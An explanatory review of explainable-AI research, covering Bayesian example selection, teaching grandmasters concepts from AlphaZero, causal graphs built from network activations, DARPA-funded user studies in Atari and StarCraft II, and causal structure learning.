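A program can also sample sets according to their teaching probability without summing over all of them. It draws a set at random, keeps it with a probability equal to its fidelity, and otherwise draws again. If the average fidelity is 0.5, this takes two draws on average.

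Random search is not enough when good sets are so rare that a program is unlikely to find one among the sets it can score. If one set in ten million is good, a million independent draws have only about a 10% chance of including one. Good sets become rare when they have to meet several conditions at once. If one set in ten leads the explainee model to the network's label for a given photograph, and success on each photograph is independent of the others, only one set in a million will work for six photographs.

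The number of example sets a program can score depends on the explainee model. With PLDA, each photograph passes through ResNet-50 once and the rest is simple arithmetic. If each score took a second, as it might with a language model standing in for the user, a million scores would take about eleven and a half days. For sets with more than a few examples per category, Yang and colleagues recommend more efficient methods, such as a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best sets found so far, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from set to set by small changes and visits each in proportion to its teaching probability.

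### When a single score is too expensive

For some models, computing even one exact score is infeasible. Eaves and Shafto (2016) addressed this problem for topic models, which are statistical models of text, in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*. A topic assigns a probability to each word, so "army" and "battle" are probable in a topic about war. Each document mixes several topics, and each of its words comes from one of them, though the text doesn't show which. The task was to choose documents from which a learner would infer the right topics.

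They write the teaching probability of a document x as

P_T(x | Θ) ∝ ℓ(x | Θ) / m(x)

Here ℓ(x | Θ) is the probability of the document if the target topics Θ are correct, and m(x) is its average probability over all the topics the learner considers possible. A document scores high if the target topics make it much more probable than topics in general do.

Both quantities are hard to compute because they require summing over every way of assigning the words to topics. Three topics and ten words allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 assignments, which a computer can add up, but twenty topics and 60 words allow about 10⁷⁸, which is too many.

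Eaves and Shafto estimated these sums by importance sampling. For example, a sum might have the terms 0, 0, 1 and 9. A program that picks one term at random and multiplies it by four will get 0, 0, 4 or 36. These average to the right answer, 10, but any single estimate is poor. If the program instead picks the 9 with probability 0.9 and the 1 with probability 0.1, and divides the term it picks by that term's probability, it gets exactly 10 every time. In practice nobody knows in advance which terms are large, so the sampling probabilities have to be guessed. The method assigns the first word to a random topic, then assigns each further word with probabilities that depend on the assignments so far.

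In a test on 512 pairs of tiny documents with known exact answers, a thousand of these guesses were as informative as about 891 ideal samples, compared with about 239 for a thousand blind assignments.

To generate new documents, the program starts with some text, changes a few words and estimates the score of the result. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, for example from 0.4 to 0.3, it keeps the change with a probability of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Because only the ratio matters, the sum over all possible documents cancels out. The program can use estimated scores in place of exact ones if the estimates are off by the same factor on average for every document. This is called pseudo-marginal sampling. The condition holds only approximately here, because m(x) is in the denominator and the average of a reciprocal is not the reciprocal of the average. But with a typical error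 of 5% in m(x), the resulting bias is only about 0.25%.

Eaves and Shafto gave a simulated learner, a topic model, between one and four documents of 20 words each and measured how far its inferred topics were from the three true ones. Selected documents led to smaller errors than random ones, but the advantage shrank as the number of documents grew and had practically disappeared at four, because random documents eventually cover all the topics by chance. Selection therefore helps most when sets are small, which limits the computation needed for the search. However, Eaves and Shafto expect the advantage to last longer for models with more topics, and selecting documents for those models takes more computation.

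For a 60-word document and 20 topics, the method needed about a thousand samples to bring the relative error down to 5%. The number of samples required grew in proportion to the number of words. Each sample also takes longer for a longer document, so total computing time should grow roughly with the square of the document's length. This is still far less computation than going through all 20^60 possible assignments of topics to words.

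The largest test used synopses of 1,000 popular films and a model with 16 topics. The synopsis of *Apocalypse Now* was the best for teaching the war topic. The two synopses most probable under the model were dramas that had nothing to do with war, so choosing documents by probability alone would have failed. The similarity between a synopsis's word counts and the topic takes much less computation, and it correlated strongly with the teaching probability for the war topic (0.93, ignoring the sign) and less strongly for all 16 topics together (0.69). Eaves and Shafto suggest using this similarity to discard most candidates before the slower scoring.

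In this test the program ranked single synopses, so the pool had only 1,000 candidates. No people took part. Eaves and Shafto wrote that the method could not yet select whole books. A topic model is also far simpler than a deep network.

### From one decision to general behaviour

Even with a faster search, a user who wants to know how a network behaves in general would have too many examples to study. ImageNet's 1,000 categories form 499,500 pairs. The workers in the ImageNet study took about six seconds per trial, and at that pace a user would need more than 800 hours to look at one set of examples for each pair. Most of these pairs don't matter, because the network never confuses the two categories. A teacher would have to find the pairs that matter, put them in a sensible order and check that the user can apply the lesson to new cases.

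Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, did this for simple simulated agents. One was a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every action and 3 for crossing mud, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. People knew that these three features mattered and had to work out how much by watching the robot. If the robot takes two extra actions to avoid mud, the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two actions. A later demonstration in which the robot drives through mud rather than take a longer detour sets an upper limit on the mud penalty.

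The program models the learner's beliefs as many weighted guesses about the three numbers. After a demonstration, guesses that agree with it keep their weight, and the others lose more weight the further they are from agreeing. Suppose the guesses are that crossing mud counts as 1, 3 or 5 actions. The two-action detour reduces the weight of the guess of 1. If the learner then predicts in a test that the robot will drive straight through the same mud, the program moves weight back towards that guess and chooses the next demonstration to correct the learner's belief. This is Bayes' rule again, but applied to evidence from the actual learner, which the explainee model in the ImageNet study never received.

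In the experiment, 204 people learned about the delivery robot and about a second agent that could ride a skateboard. They formed three groups of 68:

- The open-loop group saw only demonstrations, which the program had chosen in advance.
- The partial-loop group also took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they made a mistake.
- The full-loop group received a further demonstration after a mistake, and then more tests until they got one right.

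The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all groups, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboarder. Participants then predicted the agent's route in six new environments for each task. Lee and colleagues measured regret, which is how much less reward the predicted route would earn than the best route. Average regret was 0.42 in the open-loop group, 0.29 in the partial-loop group and 0.24 in the full-loop group. The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with the open loop (p = .027), mostly because of the harder skateboard task, where regret was 0.62 with the open loop and 0.33 with the full loop.

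Several of the researchers' other predictions failed. They had expected results to improve at each step from open to partial to full loop, but the partial-loop group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. They had also expected people in the full-loop group to pay closer attention, find the teaching easier to use, report more improvement and feel that they understood the agent better. None of these ratings showed an overall effect of the teaching method, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the gain. In the skateboard task, people rated the partial loop as less usable than demonstrations alone (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5), perhaps because it pointed out their mistakes without offering another demonstration.

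The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the belief model. The full-loop group practised with feedback, which generally helps people learn, and no group received the same practice with randomly chosen remedial examples. The agents were also unusually easy to summarise, since three numbers determined everything they did. Nobody has such a summary for ResNet-50, and a program that tracked a user's beliefs about it would first need a way to represent the possible beliefs.

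### Language models

In the ImageNet study, the target Θ was one of two labels, but a language model produces text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens, and a user rarely needs to predict one exactly. The designer has to choose a coarser target, such as whether the model will refuse a request or whether its answer will contain an error. The target is then one of two labels again, but it leaves out most of what the model does.

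The pool of examples is also a problem, because companies often keep their training data private. A program could instead use prompts and the model's own responses, much as the delivery robot's demonstrations came from the robot, but these would show what the model does and not what it learned from. The explainee model is the hardest part to replace. PLDA gives the probability that someone who has seen four photographs will choose a label, but no comparable formula exists for someone who has read four conversations. Simulated participants could supply an estimate, but designers would have to run a language model every time they scored a set.

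Having a language model write the explanation might be simpler than selecting examples. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having language models explain a small logic program that had learned how to find faults efficiently. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty gate and had to choose the most informative first test, the one that splits the possible fault locations most evenly. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while one that separates a single location from the other seven yields 0.54 bits.

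Some language models translated the logic program into plain English, another combined their accounts into an explanation, and three rated the explanations. Human experts checked the highest-rated ones for errors and chose which to use. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without an explanation, 62 read the language models' text and 42 read a short text by experts. All practised with visual feedback, then solved new problems with circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. The same strategy works well on all three.

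The explanations made no significant difference in any of the three domains (p = .32, .85 and .41). The language models used as judges had nevertheless rated this pipeline's text above both direct answers from a single language model and hand-written templates from earlier studies in which people had learned successfully. Their high ratings therefore did not reliably indicate whether people would learn.

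Ai and colleagues suggest that the generated text was too long and complex for the task, and that the judges didn't penalise this. Their evidence is that the experts' shorter text helped the 56 people who had done well on their first trial with the circuits, while the generated text didn't. That comparison was exploratory, and across all participants the experts' text had no significant effect either. With about 40 to 60 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better explanations. But the experts had already checked the generated text for technical errors, so a model that is only more accurate may not teach better.

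### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn from a strong network's examples comes from chess. The program AlphaZero became better than any human player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people don't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

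The researchers represent a concept as a list of numbers v, most of them zero, that they can compare with the network's activations. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Let z⁺ be the activations at some point along the preferred continuation and z⁻ those at the same point along a worse one. The researchers searched for a v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

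at every point, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Such a v captures something that AlphaZero's plan brings about and the inferior plans don't. Reversing the inequality gives concepts that the plan avoids. The method then collects other positions in which the same v satisfies the same conditions and uses them as examples of the concept.

This produced far too many concepts to try on people, so the researchers first tried them on a student model, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the example positions. They trained the student on some examples of a concept and tested it on others. It improved considerably more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Screening with this student eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping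 only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games described better than patterns from human games did. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. The student had the same role as an explainee model, but the researchers used it to choose which concepts to teach instead of which examples to show.

Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the score measures fidelity.

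| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. One concept involved quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice much later, and the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. Nobody had told the players what the concepts were, and the researchers could describe them only roughly, so whatever the players learned came from the examples.

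Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four grandmasters and about a hundred answers. The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. The machine student had been compared with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the general lesson that AlphaZero tends to play moves that look wrong to a human player. The researchers concede this but argue that players at this level look for unnatural moves anyway. The same doubt arose about the saliency maps in the ImageNet study.

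Chess also avoids most of the obstacles that language models present. The output is a single move, AlphaZero can analyse as many positions as anyone wants, and an earlier version of the network is available as a student. The people were also exceptional, since a world champion can work out what a few positions have in common, while most users of an image classifier or a chatbot would need much more help.

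## Building a causal model from a network's activations

In the chess study, the researchers used the concepts they found in AlphaZero's activations only to select positions for the grandmasters. Harradon and colleagues also extract concepts from a network's activations, but they make each one a variable in a causal graph, so a user can ask what the network would have output without that concept.

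### The trouble with intervening on neurons

A network is already a causal graph in which every neuron is a variable, but its numbered neurons mean little to a user. Harradon and colleagues also object to using this graph because the activations within a layer are correlated in complex ways. Setting one activation by hand can break these correlations and leave the layer in a state that no photograph would produce. The network still outputs a label, but it may be misleading.

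Suppose two neurons in a pedestrian detector have the same activation on every photograph, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, so it has never affected a decision. If both activations are 5 and a researcher sets one to zero, the difference becomes 5, and the output may change completely. The experiment would suggest that the neuron matters a great deal, although the other neuron always cancels its contribution on real photographs.

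### Compressing activations into concepts

Harradon and colleagues train autoencoders to get better variables. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is the activations of one layer, and the code is a stack of small images. Each of these concept images shows where in the photograph a feature is present and how strongly. The concept images should be few, each should mark connected areas with a consistent visual feature, and together they should keep all the information the network needs to classify the photograph.

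Training pursues these aims by minimising a sum of three losses:

L = λ_shallow L_shallow + λ_deep L_deep + λ_int L_int

Write a for the layer's activations, a′ for the version that the autoencoder rebuilds, and r for the rest of the network, which turns activations into label probabilities. Then

L_shallow = Σ |a′ᵢ − aᵢ|

L_deep = KL(r(a) ‖ r(a′)) = Σ p ln(p / p′)

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the network gives each label with the original and the rebuilt activations. The shallow loss measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals, and the deep loss measures how much the difference changes the network's answer. The interpretability loss, L_int, penalises codes with many nonzero values and codes that change abruptly from one position to the next. It also has a cross-entropy term. Together these penalties are supposed to produce smooth concept images that vary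 independently of one another.

The deep loss gets by far the larger weight of the two reconstruction losses. Suppose the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9. One reconstruction of the activations has a total error of only 0.3 but lowers the probability to 0.8, for a deep loss of 0.037. Another has a total error of 1.5 but leaves the probability at 0.9, so its deep loss is zero. With equal weights, the first reconstruction has the lower combined loss, at 0.34 against 1.5. If the deep loss counts a hundred times as much, the second has the lower combined loss, at 1.5 against 4.0. The autoencoder can then drop details that don't affect the label, which gives it more freedom to produce readable concepts. This helps most in the early layers, where activations represent little more than edges and no simple formula maps them to a label.

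Harradon and colleagues train the autoencoder for the earliest layer first, insert it into the network, and then train the next one on the altered network. They describe using three or four autoencoders per network, spaced evenly. They set the weights λ by looking at the results and changing the weights by factors of ten until the output "seemed reasonable", which took one or two rounds per data set. Their judgment therefore helped determine the concepts, and other weights might have led to different concepts and a different causal graph.

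Inserting the autoencoders also changes the network, so the explanation strictly applies only to the altered version, just as the examples in the ImageNet study explained a hybrid. The deep loss keeps the altered network close to the original, but the paper doesn't report how often their predictions differ.

### Zeroing concepts and fitting the graph

The next step is to run many experiments on the altered network. For each photograph, a program independently sets each concept image to zero with probability 0.1, then records the values of all the concepts and the final output. Zeroing a concept in an early layer changes the concepts in later layers, so the records show effects inside the network as well as on the label.

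Harradon and colleagues expect emptying a concept image to be safer than zeroing neurons, because the decoder has learned which activations go together and should turn the edited code into plausible ones. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, because the decoder's training may never have included a photograph that leaves this concept image empty and all the others as they are, even though the penalty on nonzero values means that any one of them will often be empty.

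The program then drops concepts that hardly vary and averages each remaining concept image into a single number. It sorts these numbers into two bins, effectively "low" and "high". Two bins were enough to maximize the likelihood of the recorded data under the model. Averaging keeps the graph manageable but discards position, so a head could give the same value whether it is on a pair of shoulders or beside a pair of shoes.

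Finally, the program fits a Bayes net, a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. The concepts from each autoencoder depend only on those from the one before. The earliest concepts depend on the photograph's true label and any other labels it has. For VGG-16, a widely used image network, the published results list 14 concepts, four of them from the last autoencoder. If the output depends on those four, its table needs 2⁴ = 16 rows, one for each combination of low and high. With 20 concepts in the last layer, it would need more than a million rows. With 14 concepts, about 23% of the photographs (0.9¹⁴) would be processed with no concept zeroed, and any particular pair would be zeroed together in only 1%.

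The researchers assumed this layout and left inferring the arrows from data to future work. The direction of the arrows is safe to assume because a later layer can't influence an earlier one. It is less safe to assume that each level depends only on the one before. That holds for complete activations, but two photographs can have the same lows and highs at one level and still differ in details that affect the output.

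In addition, the experiments could only set a concept to zero, not switch it on, so the effect of a "high" value has to be estimated from photographs in which the value was already high. Suppose that a clear outline is more common in daylight and that daylight also helps the network in other ways. Unless the data set has a label for daylight, part of daylight's effect may appear in the graph as an effect of the outline.

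### Expected causal effect

Once the graph is complete, a user can ask which concepts mattered for a decision. Harradon and colleagues define the effect of setting concept c to a value as

effect = P(output | do(c), Z′) − P(output | Z′)

Z is everything the user has observed, such as the network's output, and Z′ is the part of it that c can't influence. The formula compares an intervention with no intervention at all, whereas the usual measure compares two interventions. The expected causal effect is the average over the values of c, each weighted by its probability given all the evidence Z:

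expected effect = Σ P(c | Z) × effect(c)

Suppose the output is "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.9 if an intervention sets the outline concept to high (c = 1) and 0.5 if it sets it to low (c = 0). The concept is high in 60% of photographs, and nothing else influences both the concept and the output. The probability of "pedestrian" without intervention is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Setting the concept to high has an effect of 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16, and setting it to low has an effect of 0.5 − 0.74 = −0.24. The average depends on what the user has observed:

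| Evidence | Weight of c = 1 | Weight of c = 0 | Expected causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The output is "pedestrian" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| The output is "pedestrian" and c = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |

The top row is zero because, without confounding, the two effects always cancel when we weight each by the probability of its value. Observing the output raises the probability of c = 1 to 0.54 / 0.74 = 0.73 by Bayes' rule, so the positive effect gets more weight. The 0.16 in the bottom row depends on excluding c from Z′. If Z′ included c, the baseline would already be 0.9 and the effect would be zero.

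The same concept in the same network can score 0, 0.05 or 0.16, depending on the evidence used, while the ordinary comparison of high with low levels of the concept gives 0.4. Harradon and colleagues rank concepts by their expected causal effect over a whole data set but don't specify which evidence they used. A published value of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that removing the concept lowers the probability of the label by five percentage points.

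The order of the ranking can also mislead, because the score depends partly on how much a concept varies. A low score can mean that the network ignores a concept or that the concept is nearly always present. For example, another concept might be high in 98% of photographs, and setting it to low might reduce the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.9 to 0.1, twice the reduction from removing the outline. But when the only evidence is the output "pedestrian", this concept's expected causal effect is just 0.014, about a quarter of the outline's.

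### Birds and pedestrians

Harradon and colleagues applied the method to three networks: VGG-19 on photographs of 200 bird species, and both VGG-16 and a small six-layer network on the INRIA pedestrian photographs. To interpret a concept, they displayed its concept image beside the photographs with the most similar concept images and looked for what these had in common. On the birds, a concept from the earliest autoencoder seemed to mark heads, and one from the next seemed to mark body colour. For the six-layer network, the paper mainly shows a drawing of its graph.

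The fullest results are for VGG-16. They cover five levels of autoencoders, although the text mentions only three or four. These are the highest-ranked concepts at each level:

| Level, from input to output | Highest expected causal effect | What the concept seemed to mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 | Not named |
| 1 | 0.028 | Not named |
| 2 | 0.057 | Not named |
| 3 | 0.097 | A person's outline |
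| 4 | 0.175 | Not named |

The paper does not name the concept with the largest effect on the network, so a user would learn that something in the last level matters but not what it is. The outline ranks second, and on one photograph it had the largest effect of any concept, 0.13. A concept that seemed to mark feet ranks last, with an effect of 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues infer only that the visibility of feet "may not" have a major impact. Their caution is justified, because the concept may have varied very little.

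The highest effect rises by a factor of 1.7 to 2 from each level to the next. The structure of the graph may partly cause this increase. An early concept can affect the output only through the low and high values of every later level, and each step weakens the connection. If switching on an early concept raises the probability of a later one by 0.5, and the later one raises the probability of the output by 0.4, the early concept's effect on the output is only 0.2. The network itself also passes details from layer to layer that the two bins discard. Comparing concepts at the same level is safer, as with the outline and the feet, which both come from level 3.

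The concept names are the weakest part of this approach. Two or three people looking at a row of similar photographs may agree to call a concept "outline" when it responds to vertical edges against a plain background. Harradon and colleagues didn't ask users to name the concepts or to predict anything from the graph, and they don't report testing the graph's predictions on interventions it hadn't been fitted to.

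### First tests with users

The company developed the method further in its CAMEL project. Gunning and Aha describe a version that looks for user-defined concepts, includes or removes them in experiments, and presents the resulting causal model as a narrative. Because the concepts are named in advance, this approach would avoid having to name them by eye.

*Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) tested such an interface on 22 people who classified photographs of pedestrians. The explanations increased their trust in the system and their willingness to accept it, but didn't help them predict its output. The team wanted to let people "correctly interpret" the system, so the lack of improvement in prediction matters more than the gains in trust and acceptance.

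The next test used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player scores by covering the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as the reward, played the game. Its network estimates how much future reward each move will bring. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report an experiment they first presented in 2019.

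Their interface plotted how far the agent's estimates of future reward were from what it later earned, and how different the current state of the game was from anything in its training. The program measured that difference by comparing activations in the network's second-to-last layer. A short text interpreted the plot. The interface also reported how the agent would do after a change to the game, such as an added line or a different starting position. A green border meant the agent would still earn more than 75% of its usual reward, and a red border meant it would not. The interface did not show a causal graph of the network.

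Eighteen people watched three agents play. About half of the participants had this interface, and the rest had only the video. All the participants then rated statements from 1 to 5.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.60 | 3.32 | .058 |
| Acceptance | 2.67 | 4.02 | .03 |

The abstract reports a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance, but according to the results section, the difference in trust was not significant. The p-value for trust also corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .12. The difference in acceptance is less impressive than it looks, because three of the four questions asked whether the interface helps people understand how the player will perform, and people who had seen only a video had little basis for agreeing. In a separate task, participants predicted the agents'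 performance from 36 still frames, and those with explanations did only slightly better.

Higher trust may not even have been the right outcome. These agents played well only on boards almost identical to those they had trained on, and the interface was built to reveal this. Someone who understood this limitation should have become less confident in the agent on unfamiliar boards, but an average over general statements such as "I feel that it performs well" can't show whether lower trust came from understanding or disappointment.

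### An agent with no strategy to explain

In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) were trying to explain game-playing agents when they discovered how poorly the agents generalised. They wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on had the enemy not been there". The trained agent seemed to play that way, turning into a side passage at the last moment before a collision. But when they changed the game to test such statements, its responses followed no consistent pattern.

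After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect the agent instead of their software. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already covered, and moved the player elsewhere. The agent's score fell sharply after each change, even though a game without enemies ought to be easier. They concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule.

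More varied training helped in other games. In CoinRun, which generates many versions of its levels, agents trained on 10,000 versions succeeded on 80% or 90% of versions they had not seen, depending on the learning algorithm.

Druce and colleagues overstate their result when they call the Amidar agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable". The network computed each move from something on the screen, and researchers could in principle find out what by intervening. The experiments do show that the agent was not acting to avoid enemies. A person watching it would have explained its moves that way, so the causal method succeeded in exposing a mistake, even though it did not give the team the explanation they had hoped for.

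### Saliency maps in the same games

Researchers have also used saliency maps for such explanations, often without further experimental evidence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that rested on saliency maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. All three researchers worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, CAMEL's partner, and Jensen also co-wrote *Brittle AI*.

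Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind using Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which a researcher can move every object. They changed the state of the game and had it draw the new screen. Most saliency methods instead blur or cover pixels, which can produce a picture that the game would never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A well-known claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and a saliency map highlights the area around the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, the highlight grew weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle along with the wall didn't restore it. This undermines the map as evidence for the claim. The agent might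 still aim at tunnels, since the test measured the highlight and not where the ball went.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggests that the agent used the score to guide its play. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less, to varying degrees, mostly because it died earlier, so the score did influence its play. But the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way under all four interventions, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.27.

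Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although closer enemies had also seemed more salient, as one would expect if the agent watched out for them. The correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, and saliency barely changed when the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses about an agent, which then need to be tested by experiment. They tested only one type of agent in two games, but a few failures are enough to show that a map isn't sufficient evidence. The score experiment also weakens the case for calling an agent's behaviour "unexplainable". At least part of the Amidar agent's behaviour had a definite cause, even if no player would have thought of it, though this agent had learned with a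 different algorithm from the one in *Brittle AI*.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) repeats the complaint that LIME and other methods confuse correlation with causation, and objects that explanations can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. This objection confuses what predicts the outcome with what influences the network's output. LIME does intervene on the input, though crudely, by hiding parts of it. A variable that is useless for predicting an illness may still influence the network's diagnosis, and an explanation of the network should then highlight it.

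### Explanations for a teammate in StarCraft II

For its final study, the CAMEL team stopped drawing its variables from activations. Druce and colleagues argue that causal questions are usually about things like a pedestrian's clothing, while the network's inputs are pixels, and that changing pixels can give misleading answers about clothing. They therefore learned a separate causal model, with plainly meaningful variables as inputs and the agent's action as output. They suggest adding activations in future to make such a model more accurate.

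The setting was a small scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. Two groups of five marines defend a base against three attackers at a time, and a person can command both groups or hand one over to an AI. Each surviving marine earns 20 points and an undamaged supply depot earns 100, so a perfect round is worth 300. After a round, the person reviews a replay, selects an action and reads what would have changed that action. The military calls this an after-action review, and *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes using the same format for human-AI teams in general.

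XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, from a public collection of the DARPA programme's results, describes how the model works. A program derives variables such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. The model then searches for values that would have led to a different action and states the result in a sentence, such as that the AI would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. After training on several hundred rounds, the model predicted the AI's actions in new data with over 99% accuracy.

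The StarCraft model's 99% accuracy on recorded rounds shows that it predicts well, but not that it has the right causes. If enemies in the top half tend to appear together with some other condition, the model could include the wrong one as a cause and still be 99% accurate on those rounds.

With a correct model, we still have to choose among its answers, because many different changes would have altered an action. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. Some flowers died because the gardener didn't water them. They would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but nobody explains their death by saying that she didn't. People choose the relevant cause without effort, but the team considered automating that choice an open research problem.

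Participants first played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after seeing explanations. Druce and colleagues report that the explanations helped people understand the AI better and get better results, and that they found no significant improvement without explanations. People also became better at deciding when to use the AI. Charles River Analytics also reports that the evaluation supported all the major hypotheses and that participants rated the explanations as useful. Neither account includes the number of participants, their scores or the size of the improvement. Moody, Druce and Niehaus later presented a playable version in *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (2022).

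This is the project's best result, and the only one of its three user studies that reported people understood the AI better. It is hard to say how much the causal model contributed, because an experimenter led each participant through a tutorial, had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. Participants had also had more practice by then. Comparing them with people who received the same tutorial and replays but no causal statements would have isolated the model's effect.

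The participants' mistakes resembled belief projection. They had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II and expected the AI to behave like the game's commercial opponents or like a person. One said the AI was "scared of the big enemies". Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Others gave up on the AI after a few bad rounds.

The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the rounds by planting rules that made it stop attacking and walk towards the enemy in certain situations. One rule applied whenever the player had an odd number of marines and an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant. Many people who worked out this rule positioned their own marines to draw enemies out of that quadrant. Because the researchers had planted the rules, they could check explanations against a known right answer. But the rules also suited the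 method unusually well, since they were short and used the same kinds of variables as the explanations. With VGG-16, nobody knew in advance what rule the network followed, or whether it could be expressed in terms of features such as outlines and feet.

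## Learning the causal graph instead of assuming it

In the layered graph that Harradon and colleagues fitted to VGG-16, every concept depends on every concept at the level before. No arrow between neighbouring levels can be missing, but the probability tables can become enormous. A concept with m parents needs a table with 2^m rows, which is 1,024 for ten parents and about 270 million for 28. Having 28 parents is realistic because the concept labels in the VGG-16 results run up to 28, although most of those concepts hardly varied and dropped out. Harradon and colleagues expected better autoencoders to add many more arrows, and suggested learning which arrows to include.

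If only three of the 28 possible parents matter, the table shrinks to eight rows, and the same photographs give a much better estimate for each one. The graph is easier to read, and a user can also learn from a missing arrow. Inferring the arrows from data or from interventions is called causal structure learning.

### How tests remove arrows

Suppose a pedestrian detector has three concepts (legs, outline and head), and nobody knows which influences which. Each is high on half of the photographs. Legs and outline match (both high or both low) on 80%, and so do outline and head. Legs and head match on 68%.

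The PC algorithm, a classic method of structure learning, starts with a link between every pair of variables and then tests which ones to remove. Legs and head are related, so a simple test keeps their link. The algorithm then tests them again among photographs with the same outline value. The head is high for 80% of photographs with a high outline and 20% of those with a low outline, whether the legs are high or low. Once the outline is known, the legs give no further information about the head, so the algorithm removes the link between legs and head.

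Two links remain, and three graphs fit them. The influence could run in a chain from legs through outline to head, or in a chain the other way. It could also fork, with the outline influencing both legs and head. All three graphs give exactly the same probability for every combination of values, so more photographs would never settle the matter. One intervention does. If a researcher sets the outline to low on every photograph, the graphs predict different results:

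| Graph | Legs high | Head high |
|---|---|---|
| Legs → outline → head | 50% | 20% |
| Legs ← outline → head | 20% | 20% |
| Legs ← outline ← head | 20% | 50% |

Observation alone can sometimes determine the direction of a causal link. Suppose legs and head are unrelated, each is high in half of the photographs, and the outline is high whenever at least one of them is. Among photographs with a high outline, the legs are high in two thirds, but if the head is low, the legs must be high. Legs and head are therefore related once the outline is known. In a graph whose two links join the outline to the legs and to the head, this happens only if both arrows point into the outline. The PC algorithm uses this pattern to orient the links it can and leaves the others without a direction.

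### What the tests take for granted

Inferring arrows from independence tests requires several assumptions. One is that, once its direct causes are held fixed, a variable is independent of every variable it doesn't influence. Another is that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones. If darkness makes both legs and head hard to detect and the data don't include darkness, the PC algorithm will link legs and head even if neither influences the other. Some algorithms allow for hidden variables, but they leave the direction of more links undetermined.

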